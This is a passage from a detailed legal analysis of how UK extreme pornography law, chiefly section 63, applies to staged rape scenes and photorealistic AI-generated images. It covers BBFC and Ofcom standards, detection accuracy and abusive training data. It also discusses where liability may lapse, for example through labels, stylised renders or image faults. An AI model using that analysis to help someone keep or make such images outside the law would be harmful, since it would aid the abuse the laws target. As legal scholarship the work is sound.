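Lord Faulks, replying for the government, said the portrayal had to be realistic but "it does not have to be real". He thought the Bill was clear enough as it stood, with the help of the revised notes. He did not address Howe's point about computer-generated images.

Thornton had also proposed a rule, similar to Scotland's, that courts must consider the descriptions and sounds that accompany an image. Faulks thought this unnecessary because a court could already take all relevant evidence into account. English prosecutors can cite his answer to rely on a title or soundtrack, but it could also help defendants. If a caption that presents a film as genuine makes the act seem more real, credits that name the performers might make it seem less real. Neither captions nor credits should matter much if "realistic" only means lifelike.

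Thornton withdrew her amendments, and the Act never included the words "real or simulated". She warned that in five years Parliament might find there had been no prosecutions because it had got the balance wrong.

Others had tried to narrow the law instead. In 2008 peers tabled an amendment to confine the whole extreme pornography offence to images that recorded an actual sexual offence, according to Melon Farmers' *Extreme Pornography News* (2008). In a 2014 submission to Parliament, Backlash, a group that campaigns for sexual freedom of expression, similarly proposed dropping the rape category or limiting it to images that someone had provably made or distributed without consent. Parliament adopted neither proposal, though either would have protected the owner of a staged film whose performers had agreed to everything, however convincing they were.

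### How a court would interpret "realistic"

As ministers promised, the explanatory notes describe the offence as covering real, simulated and staged acts. But the notes are not part of the Act, and Parliament does not vote on them. The responsible government department writes them to make an Act accessible to people without legal training, according to the legislation website's page for the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*.

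English courts use such notes with some caution. In *Westminster City Council v National Asylum Support Service* (2002), Lord Steyn said that judges could consult them to understand an Act's background and the problem it was meant to solve, but could not treat the government's wishes about the Act's scope as the will of Parliament. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), a court may also consider what a minister told Parliament if the statute is ambiguous and the minister's statement is clear. Judges have been wary of using that rule to resolve an ambiguity against a criminal defendant.

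For an ordinary staged film, the prosecution hardly needs the notes or the ministers' statements, because the statute requires a realistic portrayal and a convincing performance meets that requirement. Both sources confirm that "they were only acting" is no answer to the charge. They are much less useful against a defendant who says that the acting was unconvincing, because the notes allow the act to be simulated but the statute still requires the simulation to be realistic.

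The Court of Appeal's better-known decisions on section 63 do not settle how convincing an act must look. *Okoro* was about possession, and *Baddiel* was about whether images were pornographic. An earlier appeal, which the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) summarises in LCCSA's *[2009] EWCA Crim 2965* (2009), was about what a defendant must know. The LCCSA also summarises *R v Robert Burns* (2012), which was about the length of a sentence.

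"Realistic" is also an ordinary English word, so a judge may leave its meaning to the jury, and two juries could disagree about the same film. Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression, reported the solicitor Myles Jackman's criticism that judging whether pornography is "realistic" is dangerously subjective. Backlash, which Jackman advised, asked for absolute clarity. It feared that people would be unable to tell an illegal portrayal of rape from the large amount of pornography that shows sex and bondage.

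They had a point, because a person who owns such a film has to guess what a jury would think of the acting and could go to prison for guessing wrong. Removing the requirement would make the law clearer but would criminalise more people. Limiting the offence to recordings of real assaults would be simple to state, but owners and prosecutors would then have to find out whether performers they had never met had consented.

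### The BBFC's standard for pornography

The BBFC avoids much of this difficulty because its test for pornography does not depend on realism. Its published list of unacceptable content includes the portrayal of sexual activity "that involves real or apparent lack of consent". The BBFC also refuses any physical restraint that prevents participants from showing that they have withdrawn consent.

The word "apparent" makes this standard much wider than section 63. If a character appears not to consent, the scene is unacceptable. An examiner does not have to find out whether the performers agreed or decide whether a viewer would be convinced, so showing that the participants are clearly actors does not help a distributor. Revealing Reality (2025), a research company that surveyed pornography users about regulation, summarised the BBFC's position as refusing depictions of non-consensual sexual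 activity "whether real or simulated". The other gaps that Austin described do not help a distributor either, because the standard does not require visible penetration or human performers.

The BBFC makes a narrow exception for role-play. It may allow sexual threats, humiliation or abuse if they are part of "a clearly consenting role-playing game". This appears to mean that the film must show the characters agreeing to play, for example by setting out the rules at the start. The performers' consent to make the film isn't enough, since almost any professional production has that. A film that shows the characters agreeing might get a certificate, but one in which an actor simply plays a victim will not, however obvious the acting.

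The BBFC can use a broad standard because the consequences of a refusal are limited. It refuses material that it thinks could harm viewers or encourage harmful behaviour, and a distributor who disagrees may have to cut a scene or abandon a release. Supplying an unclassified pornographic video is a crime, but a customer does not become a criminal merely because the BBFC would have refused the film.

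At second reading, Thornton suggested bringing this standard into section 63. She would have kept the obscenity requirement but replaced the wording about realistic portrayals of rape with the BBFC's description, including the words about restraint. She argued that this would simplify the law and plainly cover both staged scenes and assaults in which the viewer could not see penetration. Her amendment 36B used almost the same words in July. Faulks replied that it could criminalise possessing pornographic images of any non-consensual sexual activity.

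The BBFC's wording on restraint would have caused another problem. It would cover a film of a willing person who is tied up and gagged with no visible way of stopping the scene, even if nothing in the film portrays rape. A regulator can reasonably require a distributor to remove such a scene as a precaution, but it is harder to justify imprisoning a person for owning it.

### Rape scenes in ordinary films

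The BBFC does not apply its pornography standard to ordinary films. If it did, it could not classify a drama that included a rape. Under its guide to sexual violence, a film rated 12A may only imply rape, and a rape scene in a film rated 15 must not be detailed or prolonged. At 18, the BBFC may still intervene if "realistic portrayals" of sexual violence encourage imitation or reduce viewers' empathy, but realism alone does not justify a cut.

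The current approach dates from a policy that the BBFC (2012) announced after commissioning research from the polling company Ipsos MORI. Researchers asked 35 people in London, Bristol and Dundee to watch a range of films and interviewed them at length, then invited 21 of them to a workshop. Most expected the BBFC to intervene when a scene made sexual violence look appealing, suggested that victims enjoy rape, or invited the viewer to feel complicit in an attack. They also thought that context and a film's overall message could make a difficult scene acceptable. The sample was too small to show how common these views are among the public, and what people find unacceptable is not direct evidence of what causes harm.

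Austin, by then the BBFC's chief executive, described the same approach to MPs in 2018. In the transcript, the Women and Equalities Committee's *Sexual Harassment of women and girls in public places* (2018), he stressed that he meant regular films, not pornography. He said the BBFC would not classify scenes that suggest victims enjoy rape or that invite complicity with the attacker.

Under the 2012 policy, poor acting can sometimes count in a film's favour. Examiners consider whether a scene lacks credibility in a way that weakens its effect, perhaps because the film is dated, ridiculous or cheaply made. This is the closest the BBFC comes to the rule that IBTimes UK attributed to it. But it is one factor among several, and the policy is for ordinary films. The BBFC's list for pornography has no similar allowance.

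*The Last Duel*, a 2021 drama about a rape accusation in medieval France, shows how much the rest of a film can matter. It tells the story from several points of view, including that of the accused man, who regards the encounter as consensual, and that of the woman, in whose account he ignores her refusal and rapes her. According to the guide, the film has several features that make sexual violence more troubling, including a focus on the victim being overpowered. The BBFC also considered whether the film suggested that victims enjoy rape. Members of the medieval court believe that a woman can conceive only if she has enjoyed sex, but the examiners took into account that a modern audience would know this to be false. They passed the film at 18.

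They could make that judgement because they had watched the whole film. Someone who saw only the man's version would miss the account that contradicts it. A jury in a section 63 case may have only the clip that police found on the defendant's phone. If the clip comes from a classified film, the jury may have to decide why someone extracted it. A clip from anywhere else may not be part of a longer work that would give it context.

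## Applying these tests to photorealistic generated images

Section 63 already appears to cover a photorealistic generated image of a rape. The people in the image need not exist, as long as a reasonable person looking at it would think they were real. A generated picture that passes for a photograph meets that condition. If it also meets the others, possessing it is the same offence as possessing a convincing staged film.

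The rape category in the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* refers to the penetration of "a person", but a defendant would have a weak argument that this excludes figures made by software. The image only has to portray such an act, and a film can portray the murder of someone who never lived. If the category covered only people who exist, Parliament would have had no reason to ask whether a viewer would think the person was real.

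### Official statements about generated images

The clearest ministerial statement about generated images concerns the separate strangulation offence, which Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, introduced in the House of Lords on 9 December 2025. According to the debate record on Parallel Parliament, she explained that the strangulation could be acted or posed and the image could be AI-generated, so long as a reasonable person would find that the people looked real. She justified the two-year maximum sentence partly by saying that much of this material would not show an unlawful act actually taking place. The same is true of every generated image of a rape, but the maximum sentence for possessing one is three years.

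Her statement is useful for interpreting section 63 because the strangulation offence copies that section's wording on realism and real people. Both offences are in the 2008 Act, and courts normally give the same words the same meaning throughout an Act. The wording alone supports her reading, even if a defendant fairly objects that a minister's remarks in 2025 do not show what Parliament meant when it added the rape category in 2015.

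Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has issued guidance on section 63. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to remove illegal content, and advises them on how to recognise it. According to its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), extreme pornography includes simulated acts and acts in synthetic images such as deepfakes, if the portrayal is explicit and realistic. A manga drawing would not be realistic enough. The guidance gives deepfakes, which usually depict real people, only as an example of synthetic images, so it also covers images of people who do not exist.

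Ofcom's guidance does not bind criminal courts, and it applies a lower standard of proof than they do. A service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that the content amounts to an offence and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence, whereas a jury must be sure of guilt. The four court cases Ofcom lists for the offence date from 2007 to 2018, before the public could generate photorealistic images from text prompts, so none of them tests Ofcom's view of synthetic images.

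Prosecutors have had less official help. The November 2021 version of the CPS guidance on extreme pornography does not mention AI. It advises that "artistic representations" are unlikely to be realistic enough. A defendant could quote this, but most people would not call a picture that viewers mistake for a photograph an artistic representation. Similarly, according to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, the real-person test excludes "animated characters, sketches, paintings and the like", all of which a viewer can recognise at a glance.

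The CPS has been more direct about images of children, which fall under a different law. College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* quotes CPS guidance that high-quality AI-generated images "can pass as photographs", and that prosecutors can rely on their quality. The test for child images is whether the whole image appears to be a photograph, so this guidance does not settle how section 63 applies. But it shows that prosecutors are used to judging a generated image by its appearance.

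The result is probably the same in Scotland. Section 51A has no real-person test for prosecutors to meet, and a lifelike generated scene is "realistic" in any ordinary sense of the word.

### Why acting cues do not help

David Austin used the phrase "clearly actors" in 2014 to describe films that the new category might miss. The phrase would not work as a test for generated images, because the clues that reveal acting come from how people make films. The table lists the main clues.

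| Clue | What it suggests about a staged film | What it is worth in a generated image |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar performer | Viewers have seen her in other films | The face usually belongs to nobody, and a performer it resembles may have had no part in it |
| Credits or a studio logo | People have put their names to the production | Usually missing, and anyone can add invented names |
| A script | The performers knew what would happen | There is only a request, which nobody performed |
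| Wooden delivery | The performer is not really afraid | A still has no delivery, and stiffness in a video may be a software fault |
| The rest of the film | An interview or outtake shows the cast at ease | A single picture has no other scenes, and software can generate an interview too |

A generated image has no actors, so a law that exempted only images of people who are "clearly actors" would cover every photorealistic generated image of rape. But the exemption would presumably exist because viewers can tell that nobody was raped, and nobody is raped in making a wholly generated scene. Someone who applied that reason rather than the literal phrase would therefore acquit.

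Faked clues that a scene was acted would cause more trouble with recorded images. A man who had filmed a real assault could add credits and a generated outtake in which the victim seems to laugh with him afterwards. If "clearly actors" were the legal test, those additions would help his defence. Sellers could always pass off a recorded assault as fiction, but they used to need a willing performer or editing skill to do it convincingly.

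Parliament came closest to an acting test in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, with its exception for performers whose claim to be related is "fanciful". The exception is hard to apply to generated images because they have no performers. Two people who do not exist cannot be related, so a defendant might argue that the claim is fanciful in every generated image. A court would probably reject this argument, because the offence depends on what a reasonable person would think about the people shown, and that person is assumed to think they are real.

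### How well people recognise generated images

If most people could spot a generated image, few such images would satisfy the real-person test. Experiments suggest that they cannot do so reliably.

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 people 128 faces each, from a set of 400 real and 400 generated ones, and asked which were real. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who received some training and were told after each answer whether it was correct, were right only 59% of the time.

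Those were portraits from a generator that is now old. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft used a wider range of pictures in an online quiz. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, of which 62% were correct. They did better with pictures of people than with landscapes, which suggests that viewers find some clues in faces and bodies.

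*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants in total. Average accuracy was about 53% for images and not much better for video, at about 57%. Generators have improved much since these studies, so people would probably do worse with current output.

None of these experiments reproduces the legal test. The participants knew that some of the images were fake and were looking for signs of it, whereas someone who comes across a picture elsewhere may not be. The experiments also did not use pornographic scenes of violence, in which a generator has to draw two bodies in contact and may make more mistakes than it would in a portrait. Even so, a reasonable person could mistake a good generated picture for a photograph.

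By the time jurors in a real case see the picture, a police officer may have told them that it came from an image generator. They have to try to set that aside and decide what a reasonable person would think from looking at the picture. People tend to find flaws obvious once they know where to look, so some jurors may overestimate how easily others would have noticed them.

### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

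Software detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in a picture, and under favourable conditions they can do much better than people. Roca and colleagues reported that Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on the images from their quiz.

Detectors are less reliable on pictures that have circulated online. People may have cropped, compressed or edited these pictures, or made them with a generator that the detector's developers never saw. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using fakes that people had shared in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored 45% lower on images and 50% lower on video than in older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as expert human analysts.

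A watermark is a more direct approach. The company that runs a generator puts a hidden pattern into every picture, and its software can later recognise that pattern. A detected watermark is good evidence that an AI tool produced or altered the file, but the absence of one proves very little, because many generators don't add them and researchers have shown that people can remove existing ones.

A provenance record is a signed history that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, showing which device made the file and how it has been edited since. The signature makes the history hard to forge, but a screenshot normally doesn't include it, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures.

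A genuine watermark can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to brighten a photograph or change its background, the tool may add the same mark it adds to wholly generated images. The mark is accurate, because AI was involved, but the person in the photograph is still real. An investigator who treated every marked image as fictional could overlook a photograph of a real assault.

### Sorting 1,000 images

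Suppose the police find 1,000 photorealistic images of apparent rapes on a computer, of which 100 show recorded assaults and 900 are generated. An officer or a detector sorts them into "real" and "generated", and is equally accurate with both kinds. In the table, 62% is the score from the Microsoft quiz, 95% is roughly the accuracy Microsoft reported for its detector, and 80% is an assumed accuracy for a detector working in poorer conditions.

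| Accuracy | Recorded assaults dismissed as generated | Generated images taken for real | Recorded assaults as a share of all images sorted as "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38 | 342 | 15% |
| 80% | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 5 | 45 | 68% |

Even at 95% accuracy, nearly a third of the images in the "real" pile are generated. That share rises as generated images become more common. If only ten of the 1,000 images were recorded assaults, the same detector would put about 59 in the "real" pile, and only nine or ten of those would be real.

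If the law exempted generated images, an owner's guilt would depend on whether the picture was generated. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not, and a detector's result alone would not be enough. An owner could also claim that he had honestly believed a recording of a real rape was AI-generated, which would often be hard to disprove.

Section 63 avoids both problems because it applies to all 1,000 images if they meet its other conditions. Believing that an image is generated is no defence. The defence for people who have not seen an image requires them to have had no cause to suspect that it was an extreme pornographic image, and a photorealistic generated image can be one.

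The police still need to know which images are real, because up to 100 people may need help. A detector that is right 95% of the time would miss five recorded assaults, and a person who did as well as the quiz participants would miss 38. Investigators may have better evidence than the pictures. In a case involving AI images of children, the College of Policing describes the offender's chat records as the most important data, because officers used them to identify his source material. Without those records, they could not have protected the real children affected.

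### A visible "AI-generated" label

Suppose a photorealistic picture has "AI-generated" printed across one corner. There are two ways to apply the real-person test to it, and they lead to opposite results.

On one reading, the picture is outside section 63. The label is part of the image a reasonable person sees, and after reading it they would think that the people were not real, however lifelike they looked. This fits the wording well, because Parliament asked what the viewer "would think", not how the people look. The defence could add that courts should resolve real doubts about a criminal offence in the defendant's favour.

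On the other reading, the label is irrelevant because only the people's appearance matters. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* support this, since they describe the test as whether the people "appear to a reasonable person to be real". Levitt used similar language about the strangulation offence, as did the Ministry of Justice in its October 2026 guidance on the new offences. But the notes and the guidance are summaries, and none of these statements dealt with a label.

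The best argument for the second reading is that the first would create a loophole for recorded images. A man could print "AI-generated" on a film of a real rape, and a reasonable person who believed the label would think that the victim did not exist. Possessing the film would then be lawful under section 63. Parliament cannot have wanted that result, and a court would try hard to avoid it.

A court could sensibly treat the label as one part of what the viewer sees and let the jury decide whether it would have convinced a reasonable person. Such a person knows that anyone can add words to a picture, and may doubt them if the rest of it looks like a photograph. Small print in a corner would probably not be enough, but a company's familiar mark might be. But owners could not know in advance whether a label would protect them.

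The position of the label should also matter. A person looking at the image itself would not see a caption underneath it on a website or a watermark that only software can read. Section 63 appears to mean that only words inside the picture could help a defendant.

In the offences concerning strangulation and relatives, the test of whether the people shown are real depends on the image alone. The 2026 offence concerning people who are, or are pretending to be, under 16 is worded differently. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the reasonable person takes account of any sound or information associated with the image, including when deciding whether the people are real. A caption describing the picture as AI-generated might therefore help a defendant who possessed it along with the image. The government may not have intended this. A human-rights memorandum on the amendments, the Home Office's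 *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), described the real-person test for this offence as based on looking at the image, and mentioned associated information only in connection with age.

Even without labels, the test may become harder to apply as people get used to generated images. In 2008 a reasonable person who saw a lifelike picture of a stranger would assume the stranger existed, but today they might be unable to tell. If the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person would positively think the people were real, growing suspicion could gradually take photorealistic images, including recordings of real assaults, out of the offence. A court could prevent this by asking whether the people look real, which is another reason to expect courts to adopt the second reading.

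### Stylised and faulty images

The real-person test can be an obstacle to prosecution for generated images that do not look like photographs. Ofcom's example of a manga drawing clearly fails the test. A three-dimensional render with natural lighting and believable movement but slightly too smooth skin is a harder case. Many viewers would take it for a scene from a video game, in which case section 63 does not apply even if the assault itself looks convincing.

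A picture may also combine styles, such as a lifelike woman and an obviously drawn attacker. A reasonable person would think that only the woman was real, but the rape category requires that a reasonable person would think "the persons" were real, which most naturally means both of them. If the attacker is plainly a monster, the image may also fall outside the category because the category describes penetration by another person.

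The test can exclude an image of a real victim for the same reason. If someone uses software to make a photograph of an actual rape look like an oil painting, section 63 probably does not cover the altered copy, although it would cover a photorealistic picture of a woman who has never existed. Other laws may protect the victim.

Mistakes in a generated picture can have the same effect as a drawn style. If a woman has three arms, nobody would think the picture was an unaltered photograph of a real person. An extra finger is less decisive, since many viewers would not notice it. Section 63 refers to a person "looking at" the image, which suggests ordinary attention rather than a search for faults. Ofcom paraphrases this as what a person would think "upon inspection of the image", which could imply a closer look and so would be more helpful to a defendant whose image contains small mistakes.

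The location of the mistake should also matter. Nonsense lettering on a poster in the background may reveal that software made the picture without making the people look any less real. The poster is irrelevant if the test concerns only appearance, but it could have the same effect as a label if the test is what a viewer would think after taking in the whole picture.

Some mistakes affect the depicted act instead. If the two bodies merge where they touch, the people may look real from the shoulders up while the penetration looks physically impossible. The image could then pass the real-person test but fail the realism requirement.

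Video is more complicated because a clip may look real for nine seconds before the attacker's hand dissolves into the wall, showing anyone still watching that it is generated. Section 63 applies to still images as well as moving ones, so a prosecutor could argue that the first nine seconds, or a single frame from them, already meet the definition. The defence would say that the defendant possessed one clip and that the jury should judge it as a whole. The section's wording does not clearly support either argument.

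The outcome in these cases can depend on luck. Two people may type the same request, and one gets a flawless picture while the other gets a picture with an obvious error, such as a woman with an extra arm. Section 63 clearly covers only the first picture. As generators improve, fewer pictures will contain such errors, and the offence will cover more of what people request without any change in the law.

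### A still whose non-consent appears only in the request

For many generated images, consent will be harder to assess than realism. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a rape and the generator returns a photorealistic still of a couple having sex, with neither person showing fear, pain or resistance. The people and the act look real, but only the user's prompt indicates that it is a rape.

Ofcom treats penetration as non-consensual if the person could not consent, for instance because they were asleep or unconscious, so the image does not have to show a struggle. In May 2026 it sent pornography sites a reminder about so-called sleep content. According to Ofcom's *Extreme pornography* (2026), explicit and realistic depictions of sex with a sleeping or unconscious person are likely to be illegal under section 63. A generated still could therefore meet the consent element if the woman was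 clearly unconscious. If her eyes were merely closed, the picture would be ambiguous, and a court might ask what the user had requested.

Section 63 has no express rule on descriptions, so English law does not clearly settle whether a court may look at the request. For life-threatening acts, a neighbouring category, the CPS tells prosecutors that the act should be "obvious on the face of the image", without speculation about what might happen next. A defendant could argue that non-consent should be equally obvious, but the comparison is inexact because a lack of consent is usually harder to see than a life-threatening act.

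The request could still be useful evidence in an English trial. It may show that the defendant made the picture and knew what it was likely to contain, which would defeat a claim that he had no cause to suspect it. It might also help a jury interpret something visible but ambiguous, such as a hand around a wrist. Lord Faulks's statement in 2014 that courts could consider all relevant evidence supports this use. A court would go much further if it used the request to establish non-consent that the picture does not show, because it would then convict the defendant of possessing what he had asked for instead of what he had received.

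Some generators store the user's prompt in the picture file, but the prompt is probably not part of the image. The definition of an image covers data that someone can convert into a picture, and the stored text is not what the viewer sees after the conversion.

Ofcom's advice to online services is broader, encouraging them to consider titles, descriptions and statements from the people shown. If a user reports that the acts shown are non-consensual, the service should assume that the report is right unless other evidence contradicts it. This makes more sense for a film of a real couple, where the title or report may reveal what happened, than for a generated image, where there is nobody to give or refuse consent or make a statement. A service could remove a picture of apparently willing people because of its title, although an English jury might acquit the person who kept it.

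A prosecutor has a better chance of relying on the request in Scotland, where the court may consider descriptions of an image. The *Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982*'s wording does not limit who gave the description or when, and the request is often the fullest account of what the picture was supposed to show.

The defence can reasonably answer that nobody can describe an image before it exists, and that a request describes what the user hopes to get. Generators often omit parts of a request or render them wrongly. Some services also use a language model to rewrite the request before passing it to the image model, so the words that produced the picture may not be the user's own. The argument is weaker if the software turns the request into the file's name, or if the user copies it into a caption. The request then describes an existing picture, and Scottish law clearly allows the court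 to consider it.

Even then, the description only helps the Scottish court decide whether the image itself depicts rape. A picture of a couple laughing over breakfast does not depict rape, and describing it as rape does not change that. The still of the apparently willing couple is more difficult, because it could come from a scene of consensual sex or of rape. Scottish judges have more freedom than English ones to rely on the description to settle the question, but doing so would come close to punishing the words rather than the image.

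Many generators return four images for each request. Suppose that one shows a woman trying to push a man away, and the other three show nothing to suggest that she is unwilling. All four are illegal if a court can use the request to establish non-consent; otherwise, only the first is. An English court should probably treat only the first as illegal, unless the four are frames of a single continuous scene. A Scottish court could treat all four as illegal, particularly if they tell a story, because the 1982 Act allows it to consider the context that a narrative provides.

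In December 2025 Baroness Bertin, who had led a government review of pornography, proposed a context rule for indecent images of children that would have brought English law closer to Scotland's. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, borrowed much of the Scottish wording on descriptions, sounds and narrative, and added the setting and the conduct of the people shown. The 2026 Act instead refers to "sound or information associated with the image", and only in the offences concerning relatives and under-16s.

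That formula would probably cover a request saved alongside the picture. But the Home Office memorandum confirms that, in a possession case, the information counts only if the defendant also possesses it. Someone who keeps the picture but deletes the conversation may therefore remove the context that made the picture illegal, although prosecutors could still argue that a copy in the user's account with the service counts.

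Extending the formula to section 63 would settle whether English courts may consider a saved request. The request might help the prosecution by showing that the picture was meant to portray a rape, but it would also show that the people in it had never existed. If Parliament copied the wording of the under-16s offence, the jury would have to consider both facts, and the second could lead to an acquittal. The wording of the offence concerning relatives would avoid this, because it allows associated information to show what the scene represents but applies the real-person test to the image alone.

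## What it means for an image to have no real victim

Section 63 treats a photorealistic picture of a rape the same way whether the woman in it is the user's colleague or someone who has never existed. Most people would see a difference, and would probably explain it by saying that the picture of the invented woman has no real victim. They could mean any of four things:

- making the image involved no assault;
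- it shows nobody recognisable;
- nobody used real people's images without their consent to make it; or
- its later use harms nobody.

An image can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A film of a real rape that keeps the victim's face out of shot may show nobody recognisable, but it plainly has a victim. A sexual deepfake of a real woman also has a victim, although it involves no assault.

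Only the claims about assault and recognisability describe the image itself, meaning how it was made and what it shows. Whether people agreed to the use of their pictures is usually a question about the model's training data, and the answer is the same for every image the model produces. Whether later use harms anyone depends on who sees or shares the image. Someone who calls an image victimless because it will not change how viewers treat women is taking a side in the main dispute about these laws.

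### Resemblances, blends and borrowed names

A generated face can look like a real woman by accident. With billions of faces in the world, almost any believable one will resemble somebody, so a law that treated every resemblance as a depiction of a real person would class hardly any faces as invented. Suppose a man generates a rape scene in which the woman happens to look very like a teacher he has never heard of. While the file stays on his computer, it is hard to say what he has done to her. If someone who knows her finds the picture and posts it under her name, she is in much the same position as the victim of a deliberate deepfake, even though the picture itself has not changed.

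English law can distinguish these two stages. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created an offence of making a sexual deepfake of an adult, which took effect on 6 February 2026. The offender must intentionally create an intimate image "of another person" without her consent, so a man who had nobody in mind should have a strong argument against the charge, however close the likeness. The relevant offence for posting the picture is in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which covers sharing an intimate photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person, and defines these to include computer-made images that look like photographs. On that wording, sharing the picture could be an offence even if the resemblance began as a coincidence.

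An image blended from several people's photographs can still depict one of them. If someone merges pictures of two women but keeps most of one woman's features, her friends will recognise her, but if he merges pictures of 20, probably nobody will recognise any of them. A sensible test is whether a person who knew one of the women well would take the picture to be of her. A tattoo, a scar or a familiar bedroom could matter as much as the face. Under this test the picture is not of the women who can't be recognised, though they may still resent the use of their photographs.

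Film of a real performer's body does not become fiction when her face is replaced with an invented one, though she becomes harder to recognise. Her followers may still recognise her by her tattoos, and she may recognise herself. If she agreed to an ordinary sex scene and someone has made it look like a rape, she appears in something she never agreed to. *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), from the research group ISD, summarises comments by staff member Anne Craanen on the "embodied harms" of deepfakes, meaning the physical and psychological damage they cause. An image built on footage of a particular woman's body should therefore not count as victimless merely because the face is invented.

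The 2025 Act may not protect a performer if a man alters only her expression so that a consensual scene looks like a rape. The Act does not cover changes to an existing photograph or film of someone if they add no new intimate content and no new person, and this change arguably adds neither. Section 63 could still apply to the result, but it would treat her no differently from an invented woman.

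The case is different when a model trained on thousands of films produces a body that belongs to nobody in particular. According to MIT Technology Review, generators increasingly use performers' work this way, which threatens performers' income as well as their rights. A performer could fairly complain that software trained on her films is competing with her. This complaint is about the training and would be just as strong if the software produced only consensual scenes.

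Finally, someone may attach a real woman's name to a generated picture that looks nothing like her. People who know her will not be fooled, but strangers may be, including an employer who searches for her name. The harm comes from the caption. Because nothing in the image resembles her, it is uncertain whether the picture "appears to show" her under the English sharing offence. The law in New South Wales fits this case better. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), which compares deepfake laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that the state has made it an offence to create intimate material of a "simulated person" without the consent of the real person it is meant to represent. This offence depends on whom the maker meant to represent, so it could cover a poor likeness. If the name is invented too, viewers may be deceived about whether the woman exists, but there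 is no real woman for the deception to harm.

### Real abuse in training data

A model can learn from recordings of real assaults and still produce pictures in which nobody is recognisable. Most of what researchers know about such material comes from collections that the non-profit LAION published. The largest, LAION-5B, listed 5.86 billion images from the web with their captions. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

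Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined an earlier LAION collection of about 414 million images. They typed ordinary words into its search tool, including words for mothers, aunts and nationalities, and got back pornography, explicit rape scenes and doctored pictures of female celebrities. The tool might have favoured such results, so they also checked the text attached to the images. They found 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for South Asian people, in the caption, and 34% of these had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "rape" in the caption or web address. This is a rough measure, because the list of words also included "hot" and "adult". They also could not tell from the searches whether the rape scenes were real or staged.

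The evidence about children is firmer, because child-protection organisations keep databases of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that researchers found hundreds of matches when they compared digital fingerprints of pictures in LAION-5B with those databases. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the number at over a thousand, or roughly one picture in six million. The true number could be higher, because the method finds only images already catalogued. It also could not count recordings of adults being raped, which those databases do not list.

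LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and released a version without the detected links in August 2024, but this did not change models that developers had already trained. Newer models are harder to assess because developers are now wary of disclosing their training data. Some do filter it, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025 and removed them before training. By contrast, makers of deepfake pornography have shared a dataset that included pictures from a producer accused of coercing women into sex on camera, according to Screenshot's *AI-generated porn uses pictures of real sexual abuse for its deepfakes*.

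A model occasionally reproduces a picture from its training set. Somepalli and colleagues showed in 2022 that Stable Diffusion could do this, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts. Carlini and colleagues later recovered individual training pictures in close detail. One cause researchers have since studied is repetition of the same picture in the training set, according to *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026). *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains that a model may also return a near-identical copy when a request matches the original picture's caption, even if it starts from different random noise each time. These experiments prove that copying happens, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a copy, because the researchers were looking for one.

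If a generated picture is a near-copy of a recorded rape, the woman in the recording is its victim, just as she would be if someone had copied the file. She is a victim even if the user did not know that the picture resembled a real recording, although his ignorance may affect whether he deserves punishment.

For other pictures the connection with any particular victim is much weaker. A woman can reasonably object to a company using a recording of her rape for any purpose, including training an image generator. But her objection applies equally to the landscapes that the generator produces, and it would apply to software that produces no pictures, such as a nudity detector trained on the NudeNet dataset. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* announced that NudeNet contained abuse images. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting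 Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the collection of over 700,000 pictures included more than 120 of identified or known victims. The wrong was in gathering and using those pictures, so responsibility lies with those who built the dataset or trained software on it, not with someone who later runs the software and has no means of checking what it was trained on.

The connection is closer if a developer deliberately trains a model on recorded assaults so that it will imitate them. The model's appeal to users then comes directly from the suffering of the women in the recordings, and demand for its output could encourage people to collect more recordings. A user who knows this shares some of the blame. Even then, a law aimed at the problem would have to be based on what the developer did. Section 63 applies to a picture because of how it looks, which reveals almost nothing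 about where the model's training data came from.

### Offences that require a real person

Parliament has made some image offences depend on a real person and others not. The table compares the main ones in England and Wales.

| Offence | Must a real person be involved? | Can the image be an obvious drawing? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult | Yes | No |
| Sharing an intimate image | Yes | No |
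| Possessing rape pornography | No, but the people must look real | No |
| Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | No | Only if it derives from a photograph or pseudo-photograph |
| Possessing a prohibited image of a child | No | Yes |

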